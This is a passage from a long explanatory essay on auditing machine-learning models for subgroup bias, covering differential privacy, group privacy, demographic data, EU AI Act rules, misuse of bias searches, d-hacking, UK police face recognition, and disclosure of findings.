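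For a group of 1,000, smooth sensitivity adds almost no error. For a group of ten, it adds even more error than worst-case noise, and neither answer would help an auditor. Asking more questions increases the error, because all the questions share the same ε. With ten questions about the group of 100, the typical error would be several hundred percentage points, although a real gap cannot exceed 100.

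Most of Hamman and colleagues' experiments used much larger values of ε. In simulated data on 1,000 people, with 500 questions and an ε of 100, the average error was about three times as large for a group of 10 as for a group of 300. The attack was 65% accurate for the smaller group and no better than guessing for the larger one. The mathematical guarantee is practically meaningless when ε is 100, so the experiment shows only how well the noise worked against this attack.

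Developers can also add noise while training a model, which limits what anyone can learn about the training records from its predictions. In the CelebA experiment, noise with an ε of 0.85 reduced the accuracy of the two-model attack from 75% to 57%. Suleymanov and colleagues found that this kind of noise usually reduced membership inference to little better than guessing, but made the model's predictions much worse for some subgroups. In one set of tests on bank marketing data, the model correctly identified fewer than 5% of the customers whose true outcome was favourable, both among those under 25 and among those older. Some measures of fairness improved because the model now performed poorly for both age groups.

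In the COMPAS data, at moderate noise levels, accuracy for one small subgroup fell by up to 49 percentage points, and the membership attack still worked on that subgroup's members under most of the repairs.

### What differential privacy cannot hide

Differential privacy hides who is in a group, but not the fact that a model treats the group badly. Suppose a bank's model approves 5% of applicants in a group of 1,000 and 50% of the 9,000 others. With an ε of 1, the published gap would probably be within one percentage point of the true gap of 45 points. An audit must preserve such findings to be useful, but a predatory lender can read them too, without knowing the name of anyone in the group.

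Differences in a model's accuracy across groups can also reveal the makeup of its training data. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, gives the example of an insurer that queries a hospital's sepsis-prediction model. The insurer uses differences in the model's accuracy across age and race to work out whether the hospital trained it mainly on intensive-care or emergency patients, and so learns about those patients' demographics. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits what an observer can learn about one person's contribution, not about the data as a whole.

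Here a bias repair can help. Naidu proved that

attacker's advantage ≤ Δ × W

where Δ is the difference between two groups' true positive rates or false positive rates, whichever is larger, and W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two possible training sets differ in their mix of groups. If the model makes equally frequent errors for both groups, Δ is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. In an extreme test, in which each possible training set contained only one demographic group, a repair reduced the attacker's advantage on US income data from about 15% to under 4%. But the proof considers only the overall rate of positive predictions, so an attacker who also used the model's confidence scores might learn more.

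Philosophers and lawyers use "group privacy" to mean people's shared interest in what others can learn about their group, even if nobody identifies them individually. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who helped develop the idea, compared people to sardines. A fishing net is meant to catch the whole shoal, so we have to protect the shoal to save any one sardine. The comparison fits a lender who uses an audit to choose a neighbourhood and does not care which residents respond.

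It is harder to say who should exercise this right. A religious minority may have organisations that can speak for it, but a bias search can return a group such as women under 25 who rent their homes. Its members have probably never thought of themselves as a group, and nobody can ask them collectively whether they want the finding published. They may also disagree, because a member who hopes for a loan from the bank has more to gain from publicity than one whom moneylenders already pester.

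### The data an audit must gather

An audit for subgroup bias usually needs demographic data, which someone has to collect or estimate. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes three methods. Asking people is the most accurate and gives them the most control, but many won't answer. Paying workers to label people from photographs or text is expensive and less accurate, and some traits, such as sexuality, do not show in a face. The cheapest method is to estimate traits with software. A common American technique predicts race from a person's surname and postcode. A bank that uses it for an audit ends up with an estimate of every customer's race, which the bank may not have had before and the customers may not know about.

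Andrus and Villeneuve divide the risks into those for individuals and those for communities. An individual can suffer discrimination if the data leak, or deportation if a government demands the data. Software or a labeller may assign someone to the wrong category, or no category may fit. The organisation holding the data may also find new uses for them. For example, the US government built a tool called PATTERN from prisoners' demographic and criminal records to predict reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020, prison officials began using it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

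Communities face more surveillance, especially those that governments and companies already watch closely. Data about some members can also expose others. US immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, many of whom had never given anyone their immigration status. Some people respond by sharing less about themselves. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after learning that the company had passed this information to analytics firms.

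Broad categories can also hide the people an audit is supposed to help. The surname technique uses US census categories, so it groups Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together. An audit based on it could not find a bias that affected only one of the many communities within that category.

The wartime treatment of Japanese Americans shows what a hostile government can do with population data. In 1942, the US government began removing people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and confining them in camps. It confined about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens. The Census Bureau helped by supplying counts from the 1940 census that showed where Japanese Americans lived, in some cities block by block. The counts contained no names, but the army could use them to work out where to look. In 2007, the researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer reported that the bureau had also given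 the Secret Service details of individual Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943.

The census tables are a closer parallel to a bias audit than the list of individuals, because they also described a group. But the two differ greatly, since a census records where people live and an audit measures how a model treats them. An audit finding would be most useful for locating people if the subgroup's description included a small area, such as a postcode.

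However, discrimination can go unnoticed if nobody collects demographic data. Andrus and Villeneuve cite COVID-19 in the US, where most state and local authorities often failed to record patients' race. This obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were to the disease until the data improved. Models that ignore race can still discriminate through other information, and without demographic data their owners tend to find out only when someone complains. Andrus and Villeneuve want people to have more control over their data, not an end to its collection. One option is a data trust, in which an independent trustee manages data that people have chosen to pool.

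Refusing to collect data protects people less than it might seem. Even without demographic labels, an insider can search a model for groups it treats badly, as the Spotlight experiments showed, and a hostile organisation can guess people's race from their surnames as easily as an auditor can. The case for collection is therefore probably strongest for traits that others can already see or guess, because the data add little to what a hostile person knows. It is weaker for traits that people can keep secret, such as their sexuality or immigration status, because a leaked audit file could be an attacker's only way to discover them.

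### EU rules on sensitive data

European data protection law generally bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on the list, so an audit that uses only those two needs no exception. For the others, Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to process the data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They had to meet six conditions:

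1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the provider keeps a record of it.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
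6. The provider records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened this permission in July 2026 through a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias could exclude some groups from public services. According to the preamble, the conditions in Article 10(5) also apply to the newly covered providers and deployers.

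The European Commission had proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Parliament and the member states restored the stricter wording, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be one that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require anyone to look for bias.

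The wider permission has benefits and risks for disadvantaged groups. A bank that buys its credit model from another company can now check for ethnic bias among its own applicants, which the model's maker might never see. But more organisations will hold sensitive data, and each could leak or misuse it. Deleting the data reduces that danger, though a bank that repeats the audit a year later may have to collect it again. The ban on sharing prevents some leaks but could obstruct outside auditors.

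The six conditions in Article 4a protect the data used to detect bias, but they don't cover the findings. A finding that a model wrongly refuses half of a religious minority's creditworthy applicants is not personal data if it doesn't identify anyone. A bank could meet all six conditions, delete every record of its customers' religion and publish that finding, and Article 4a would not stop a predatory lender from acting on it.

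## Misuse by the organisation that runs the model

The organisation that runs a model faces few of the obstacles that stop outsiders from searching it for bias. A bank, for example, has its lending model, a record of every decision and the repayment history of everyone it lent to. If the bank audits for bias, it may also have recorded or estimated data on its customers' race.

The bank could have a reason to misuse this information without being hostile to any group. Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for treating people according to their group's average, as when an employer avoids hiring women because it expects them to leave sooner. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that this may be good for the firm but penalises women who were never likely to leave, and that US law generally forbids it even when it maximises profit.

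### Searching for profit instead of error

A bias search returns the group with the highest score, so changing what the score measures changes what the search is for. The Conditional Bias Scan described earlier belongs to a family of methods called subset scanning. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, which introduced its forerunner, write the general form as

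S* = FSS(D, E, F)

where D is a set of records with an outcome for each person, E is the outcome we would expect for each person, and F is a score for how far a group departs from expectation. FSS is the search itself, and S* is the group it returns. Researchers had already used subset scanning to find disease outbreaks, as *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) recounts. The last row of this table is hypothetical:

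| Use | Outcome | Expected outcome | Group returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Cases of illness | The usual number | The likely site of an outbreak |
| Bias audit | Whether a person defaults | The model's predicted risk | People whose risk the model misjudges most |
| Marketing | Whether a person accepts an offer | The average acceptance rate | People most responsive to the offer |

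Suppose a lender offers an expensive loan to a random sample of its customers and 4% accept, but in one group 60 of the 500 recipients do, or 12%. If we enter these figures in the formula that Boxer and colleagues use for wrongful flags, with acceptances in place of flags, the best-fitting q is 3.27 and the group scores about 28. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a 1 stands for a mistake or a sale. Profit is an amount of money and not a yes-or-no outcome, but Boxer and colleagues have a second score for continuous quantities, which simplifies to

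F(S) = (sum of differences from expectation)² ÷ (2σ² × number of people in S)

where σ² is the ordinary variance of those differences. A lender could use the difference between each customer's actual and expected profit.

An advertiser wants to find people who will buy only if they see the advertisement, but a high response rate can include many who would have bought anyway. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) presents a subset scan that deals with this problem. It uses the results of an experiment in which some people, chosen at random, receive a treatment, such as an advertisement, and finds the group whose outcomes differ most from those of similar people who did not receive it. Suppose 12% of one group take out a loan after seeing an advertisement and 11% do so without seeing it, while in another group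 the figures are 8% and 2%. The first group responds more often, but the advertisement adds six customers per hundred people in the second group and only one in the first.

The method also detects changes that an average would mostly hide. A betting company might find that a bonus offer barely affects average spending but makes a few people in one group spend far more, and those people could be the ones with a gambling problem.

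McFowland and colleagues did not intend their scan for this use. They applied it to a well-known school experiment in Tennessee and found a group of pupils who may have responded to having a teacher's aide in a normal-sized class, an arrangement researchers had generally considered ineffective. They do mention that Google, Amazon, Facebook and others run hundreds of online experiments a day, partly to measure how well advertisements work. Boxer and colleagues later borrowed in the other direction, taking their method of estimating expected outcomes from research on treatment effects.

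A bias search gives a company little new ability to target customers, because companies were doing this long before such tools existed. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2010 Wall Street Journal report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, such as "White Picket Fences". The credit card company Capital One used the groups to decide which cards to show people. This raised concerns about "steering", the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers.

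The demographic data that a company gathers for an audit are probably more dangerous than the software's search for subgroups. If a lender has records of race, it can find that young Black renters respond to an expensive loan, when it could otherwise find only that renters under 25 do. The EU's limits on reusing audit data address this risk, but restrictions on the software would not.

Even an honest search for errors can have commercial value. Zhang and Neill searched a model of credit delinquency and found that it overestimated the risk of 825 heavy borrowers with several kinds of late payment, predicting that 90% would become delinquent when 79% did. Members of this group made up 470 of the 496 customers the model ranked as riskiest, but only 286 after a correction. A lender could use such a finding to offer people fairer terms, or to find customers whom its competitors overcharge.

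### Discrimination that cancels out in the averages

An organisation could also treat a subgroup badly on purpose while its results for each race look equal. Hamman and colleagues give the example of an advertisement for expensive housing that only high-income White people and low-income Black people see. With 100 people in each of the four groups, these are the numbers who see it:

| | High income | Low income | All incomes |
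|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Half of each race sees the housing advertisement, so an auditor who compares the races finds no gap. But none of the Black people who could afford the housing see it. Kearns and colleagues' example of approvals by race and sex has the same pattern.

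A bias search easily exposes this targeting if it covers income. Under Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, Black people as a whole score 0, because they are half of those who saw the advertisement and half of those who didn't. High-income Black people score 0.5, because they are 0% of those who saw it and 50% of those who didn't. But all four race-and-income groups score 0.5, so the program might return any of them, including one that the campaign favours. The Conditional Bias Scan gives a clearer answer, because it compares high-income Black people with high-income White people. It predicts from the White group that nearly all high-income Black people would see the advertisement, but none do.

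But income is not a protected attribute, and many audits combine only protected ones. A search over race, sex and age could find nothing wrong with this campaign. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar case, in which a software company advertises a job only to men with strong coding skills and women with weak ones. If half of each sex has strong skills, knowing whether someone saw the advertisement reveals nothing about their sex unless we also know their skill level, in which case it reveals their sex completely. Dutta and colleagues proved that no measure based only on observed data can meet all of their requirements for detecting unjustified bias, including hidden bias of this kind, so an auditor may also need to make assumptions about what causes what.

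Dwork and colleagues warned in 2011 that equal treatment of a group does not guarantee equal treatment of its subsets, and that this "can be maliciously exploited in many ways". In their hiring example, some firms apparently interviewed enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but took less care to invite the strongest ones. A firm could even deliberately choose weak candidates and cite their poor performance to justify future discrimination.

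In another example, an advertiser shows an advertisement to 1,000 members of a group who are likely to want the product and 1,000 outsiders who almost certainly don't. If 10% of the members and 0.1% of the outsiders click, about 100 of the 101 people who click belong to the group. The advertiser can then infer that anyone who clicked is almost certainly a member, even though equal numbers of members and outsiders saw the advertisement.

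Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule that compares individuals instead of groups:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, M(x) gives person x's chances of each outcome, and D measures the difference between two people's chances. If a Black person and a White person with the same high income have a d of 0.05, their chances of seeing the housing advertisement may differ by at most 5 percentage points, but in the example they differ by 100.

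Deciding how similar two people are is difficult. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator could set the measure of similarity, or a civil rights organisation could propose one, but they call finding and justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their approach. A hostile lender could also follow the rule that similar people be treated alike and still drive away a minority. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 90 of the 100 members of a minority have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900 people. The lender could show everyone with a low score an insulting message instead of a modest loan offer, which would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else.

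Uneven results don't prove intent. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers placed housing advertisements on Facebook, varying the type of property and its apparent price. Some advertisements reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached an audience that was only 51% Black. The researchers could not tell which features of the advertisements caused the difference. A company that discriminated deliberately could blame its delivery software, and an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

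An organisation that knows which groups an auditor checks can confine its discrimination to groups the auditor ignores. It could also run the auditor's search first to see whether the discrimination would be detected. None of the papers discussed here reports a company using a bias search this way.

### Choosing the most flattering test

An organisation that can choose how to test its decisions may be able to make them look fair without hiding anything in them. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) defines discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, as choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample when that fairness may not carry over to other people. This can be accidental or deliberate. The name comes from p-hacking, in which scientists try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant.

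To demonstrate it, they trained four standard types of model on Boston mortgage data and on German credit data, using software meant to reduce the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions. They did this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into training and test sets. The table shows the gap in percentage points, first averaged over the ten splits and then for the one split in which logistic regression looked best.

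| Model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, chosen division | Credit, average | Credit, chosen division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression was the least fair model on average in both data sets, but a lender could present it as the fairest by reporting only the chosen division.

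Testing on the wrong population can have the same effect. When Black and colleagues trained and tested the mortgage models in the county that contains Boston, the random forest had the smallest gap, 1.0 percentage points. In a more rural area nearby, its gap was 5.9 points, more than twice that of the support vector machine. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 points to 30.6.

These experiments compared only men and women, and a dishonest tester could understate the gap more for a small subgroup. Suppose a model approves 40% of a subgroup and 50% of everyone else, and its owner tests it on ten separate samples and reports only the smallest gap. If each sample includes 1,000 members of the subgroup, the reported gap will average about 7.6 points. If each includes only 100, it will average about 2.5.

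The remedy that Black and colleagues propose starts from existing law. In a US lawsuit over a policy's unequal effects, the person suing usually has to show that the disparity is substantial, unlikely to be due to chance and caused by the policy. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face comparable scrutiny. They found that the US policies of the time asked for fairness tests but said little about whether the results had to hold up elsewhere. Among their recommendations are these:

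- Companies should test fairness on many divisions of the data and report the margin of error, as they already do for accuracy.
- They should record every analysis they ran before choosing a model, and register their plan for testing in advance.
- Firms that sell models should give buyers a simple way to test fairness on their own data.
- Regulators should run "discrimination stress tests" on a hypothetical population that the company has not seen.

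The stress test is the protection most relevant to concealed discrimination, because a regulator could run a bias search on the hidden population without revealing which groups it covers. Companies can still learn to pass a hidden test if they take it often enough, so Black and colleagues suggest changing the data regularly or using several datasets. Registering a plan is probably a weaker protection, since a company could run the tests privately before registering.

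### Keeping a bias after finding it

In a documented case, British police learned which groups their face recognition system treated worst, then went back to a setting that produced more errors. They use the system to compare a suspect's photograph with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned tests of the system from the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the rate of false matches in these tests was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

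Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (2025), report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the similarity score that a photograph needs to count as a potential match. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they had lost investigative leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

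At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. This figure doesn't separate correct matches from incorrect ones, so the effect on policing is unclear. There is also no sign that the chiefs wanted to harm minorities. They had a finding about which groups the errors affected, but they gave more weight to the number of leads.

The public learned of the results only in December 2025. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had heard of the bias just a week earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office answered that trained staff check every match and that it had bought a new algorithm without significant demographic differences. In November 2026, police inspectors found that the system was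 still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police, by contrast, paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

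### When repair makes surveillance more effective

Repairing a model can also harm people, as the Spotlight's developers noted of surveillance technology. Some critics therefore reject the goal of making face recognition work equally well for everyone. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, that Black people have no reason to help improve a technology that police are likely to use against them, and should oppose its use instead. On this view, people who audit the system for bias are asking the wrong question, because an accurate system may be worse than an inaccurate one when a discriminatory police force uses it.

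Surveillance products that detect ethnicity show that the worry is realistic. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used face recognition 500,000 times in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In December 2020 the research firm IPVM and the Washington Post described a 2018 Huawei document about a test of software made by the Chinese company Megvii. The document listed a "Uyghur alarm" among the functions that had passed. Huawei said this was only a test and nobody had used the system in practice.

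Neither report mentions a bias audit. Auditing face recognition for ethnic bias requires photographs labelled by ethnicity, and someone could use the same photographs to train an ethnicity detector. A government that wants such a detector can collect its own labelled photographs, though, so the audit might save it some work but is unlikely to determine whether it can build one.

Whether a repair helps or harms people depends partly on which errors it removes. If a police watchlist includes 1,000 members of a minority, cutting the rate of missed matches from 10% to 2% lets the police recognise another 80 of them. That may be welcome if they are murder suspects, but alarming if they are peaceful protesters. Reducing false matches mainly protects people the police were not looking for. In the British tests, the system found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the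 database, so there were few misses to repair and the main problem was false matches.

The effect of correcting a bias also depends on the method. When police chiefs raised the threshold for a match, they reduced both the bias and the number of people the system flagged to investigators. A better algorithm could remove the bias without making the system less powerful, and would also remove one of the main objections to using face recognition more widely. The British government published its bias reports as part of a plan to expand police use of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. By February 2026, ten forces owned live face recognition, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026).

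Accuracy also has no effect on whom officers choose to scan. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom South Wales Police officers selected for smartphone face scans in 2025, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of arrests. Officers selected them about four times as often as white people relative to population, and about two and a half times as often relative to arrests. These figures cover only 271 people. The force is reviewing its approach.

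The reply to the critics is that the errors are already harming people, as in the US wrongful arrests described earlier. In the UK, the civil liberties group Liberty has told a parliamentary committee about alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors, including one after the National Physical Laboratory's report. By November 2025, forces had not told police chiefs of any wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that London police detained him for 30 minutes after their cameras misidentified him.

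The critics' case is strongest where fixing the bias would help police find people they should not be looking for, or where publicity about the bias might lead to a ban. It is much weaker where police will keep using the system anyway and most of its errors are false matches, as in Britain. Leaving the bias in place there would do little to protect anyone from surveillance, and innocent people would continue to be wrongly matched. In November 2026 the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog for police technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). To answer the critics, the watchdog would have to examine whom police search for and scan, as well as how often the algorithm is wrong.

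## Deciding who may see audit tools and findings

The organisation that runs a biased model can usually find the bias itself, so keeping audit tools and findings secret protects the badly treated group only from outsiders. Secrecy also keeps the findings from people who might press for a repair. The balance between these effects can differ for tools and findings, because a tool works on many models and can't be recalled once copied, whereas a finding becomes obsolete once the owner repairs the model.

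### What researchers must say about misuse

Machine-learning researchers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a tool. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about harmful social impacts. In its guidance, it asks them to consider harms from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results and from misuse. It makes an exception for generic methods. A paper that improves the quality of generative models might need to mention deepfakes, but a paper on a general method for training neural networks need not mention that someone could use it to build a deepfake generator faster.

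Another question concerns safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and scraped datasets. It does not mention search software. Yang and colleagues answered "N/A" here too, because their code implements a general method and they had run it only on public data. But if a user ran the code on a model's errors, it would search for bias, like the method of Němeček and colleagues, who did warn of misuse.

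It might help to ask authors whether their program's output identifies a group of people and shows how a deployed system treats them. That question would cover a search of a bank's decisions but not a search for unusual house prices. Even a good answer would only inform readers, because authors write these statements after finishing the research, when they have little reason to hold the tool back.

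University ethics boards in the US do not fill this gap. Elisa Hurley, the director of PRIM&R, a research ethics organisation, writes that the rules for these boards prohibit them from considering how research findings might later affect society. She describes an alternative at Stanford University, where AI researchers must address a project's possible social harms before they receive funding, while they can still change the design.

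A board with this power could also suppress useful research. One reader of Hurley's article recalled a discussion suggesting that some ethics board staff would consider research harmful if it supported gun control. A board could mistake embarrassment to a hospital or police force for harm to the public, and block an audit that the affected group would welcome.

### Restricting the tools

Ghosh and colleagues, who manipulated a fair image search engine, planned to give their code and data to researchers on request so that others could develop defences "without arming attackers". A skilled reader could still rebuild the attack from the paper, but would have to train a program to alter photographs in ways that mislead software and that people can't see. Restricting access to the code therefore makes the attack somewhat harder.

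Restricting bias-search software would achieve little, because the methods are public, free software already exists, and a programmer could probably write a basic version in a few days. An outsider's main obstacle is getting the data, and restricting the software doesn't make that any harder.

Restriction can also hinder auditors. Somebody has to judge who counts as a researcher, and they might reject a tenants' association or a local newspaper but accept a lender's analyst with a university post. The people with the least money and technical skill would lose the most, because they are the least able to write their own program.

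Tool builders could instead run the search on their own website, where they can log users and block suspicious ones. But auditors would then have to upload records of people's race or disability to someone else's computer, which adds a risk of leaks. For a search built from published methods, releasing it openly seems better. Restricting access is easier to justify when a package includes demographic records or a list of the groups that a working system treats worst, because these save an attacker the difficult part of the work.

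### Ways to release a finding

An auditor who has found a badly treated group has four main options:

| Option | Who learns first | When the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone | Immediately | Outsiders can exploit the bias before the owner repairs it |
| Coordinated disclosure | The model's owner | After a set period | The owner may waste the period |
| Report to a regulator | The regulator | Possibly never | People in the group can't protect themselves |
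| Bounty | The person who finds the bias, then the owner | Depends on the terms | The owner often sets the terms |

Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security. A researcher who discovers a software flaw tells the software's maker and sets a deadline for fixing it before telling the public. Without the deadline, the company might do nothing.

Reporting a finding to a regulator has an advantage if the regulator can demand documents and order a fix, but the regulator has to receive the finding and act on it. In the British face recognition case, the data protection regulator learned of the bias only a week before the public did.

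*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) suggests that when there are genuine security or trade-secret concerns, the regulator should receive a confidential annex and the public a meaningful summary. For a bias finding, the summary might give the size of the gap and the owner's deadline for fixing it without naming the group. This would put pressure on the owner but give a predatory lender little information. But people in the group would not know that the finding concerned them, so they would have no special reason to appeal or apply elsewhere.

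### What happened after Gender Shades

The best-known test of disclosure followed *Gender Shades*, the audit of gender-guessing software. On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the paper, with the company names removed, to the three companies whose products they had tested. The New York Times reported the results 52 days later, and the published paper named the companies.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months. The gaps in this table are the differences, in percentage points, between the error rates for the worst-served and best-served combinations of sex and skin tone:

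| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Days until new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 189 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not achieve this improvement by making the product worse on average.

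Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. This suggests that naming a company makes it more likely to improve. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know whether they had improved by less than the others. The study also can't separate the effect of the private warning from that of the publicity, because the same three companies received both, and all three released their new versions after the results became public.

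Companies' claims that they have fixed bias need checking. IBM reported that its updated software had an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of about 17%. IBM had counted only predictions with a confidence score of at least 99%.

The three companies also had commercial reasons to act, because they sold competing products to customers who could switch. People assessed by a benefits office can't take their claims elsewhere, so publicity might work more slowly there, or not at all.

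### How publicity can misdirect a repair

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined the side effects of such audits. Several of their concerns are about how auditors work, such as the privacy of people in the test photographs and the use of crude labels for race and gender. Others are about what companies do after being named in an audit.

The researchers assembled photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 for each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin, and tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. By October 2019, earlier audits had named Microsoft and Amazon for their errors in guessing gender. Clarifai had not faced such an audit. These are the gaps in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups:

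| Company | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.3 | 29.5 |
| Amazon | 0.5 | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | 19.1 | 11.2 |

Microsoft and Amazon nearly eliminated the gap that auditors had publicised, but their products still had large gaps on a task that auditors had not examined. A company may therefore fix the publicised failure and leave similar ones alone. It may also improve a product it should not sell. Software that guesses gender, for example, can harm transgender people even when it is accurate for most others.

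Audits can also make companies harder to audit. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall. As Raji and colleagues point out, this stops some developers from using a flawed product, but business customers may keep using it while auditors can no longer afford to test it. If auditors publish their test photographs, companies can train on them, and the test results are then poor evidence of how the product treats other people.

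### How biased models differ from faulty software

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argue that the rules for disclosing software flaws need major changes before they can work for AI. A programmer can often prove a software flaw exists by triggering it. But every model makes mistakes, so one wrongful refusal proves little. An auditor needs enough cases to show a pattern, and the model's owner can reply that the sample was unrepresentative or that the errors are within the expected range. If only the owner has the full data, nobody else can check this reply.

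The proposal has three main parts. The owner would publish a document that states what the system is for, how well it should perform and which problems are known. Independent adjudicators would settle disputes and could examine the owner's confidential data. A program would regularly rerun the failing examples, because a bias that disappeared in one version of the model may return in a later one.

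Fixing a biased model can also take longer than fixing a software flaw. A software company may need to change a few lines of code, while the model's owner may need to collect data, retrain the model or stop using it for some decisions. Even a quick fix may not last, as in the British police example, where police chiefs reversed theirs after a month.

Perhaps the most important difference between a software flaw and a biased model is the harm each does before it is repaired. A software flaw often does no damage until an attacker finds it, so a company can sometimes argue that keeping it secret protects customers. A biased model harms people every day in normal use. If a bank takes another six months to repair its model, it will wrongly refuse applicants throughout that time, whether or not a predatory lender knows about the bias.

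The people at risk from a biased model also have less control than software users do. Someone whose laptop has a flaw can install an update or stop using the program, but a loan applicant can't update the bank's model and may not know that it exists. Cattell and colleagues note that members of an affected group need to know about a bias to adapt to it. This is a reason to tell them earlier than under the software rules, and perhaps before the model's owner has a repair ready.

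### Sending one report to many organisations

Recent proposals have focused on making AI flaws easier to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. Researchers often did not know where to send a report, and there was little evidence that AI companies shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

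FLARE-AI is an online form that lets a person write one report and choose which companies, databases and security organisations should receive it. Its opening questions include whether the flaw has already harmed anyone and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. A person reporting subgroup bias could answer yes to both, which would warn recipients that the finding might endanger the group.

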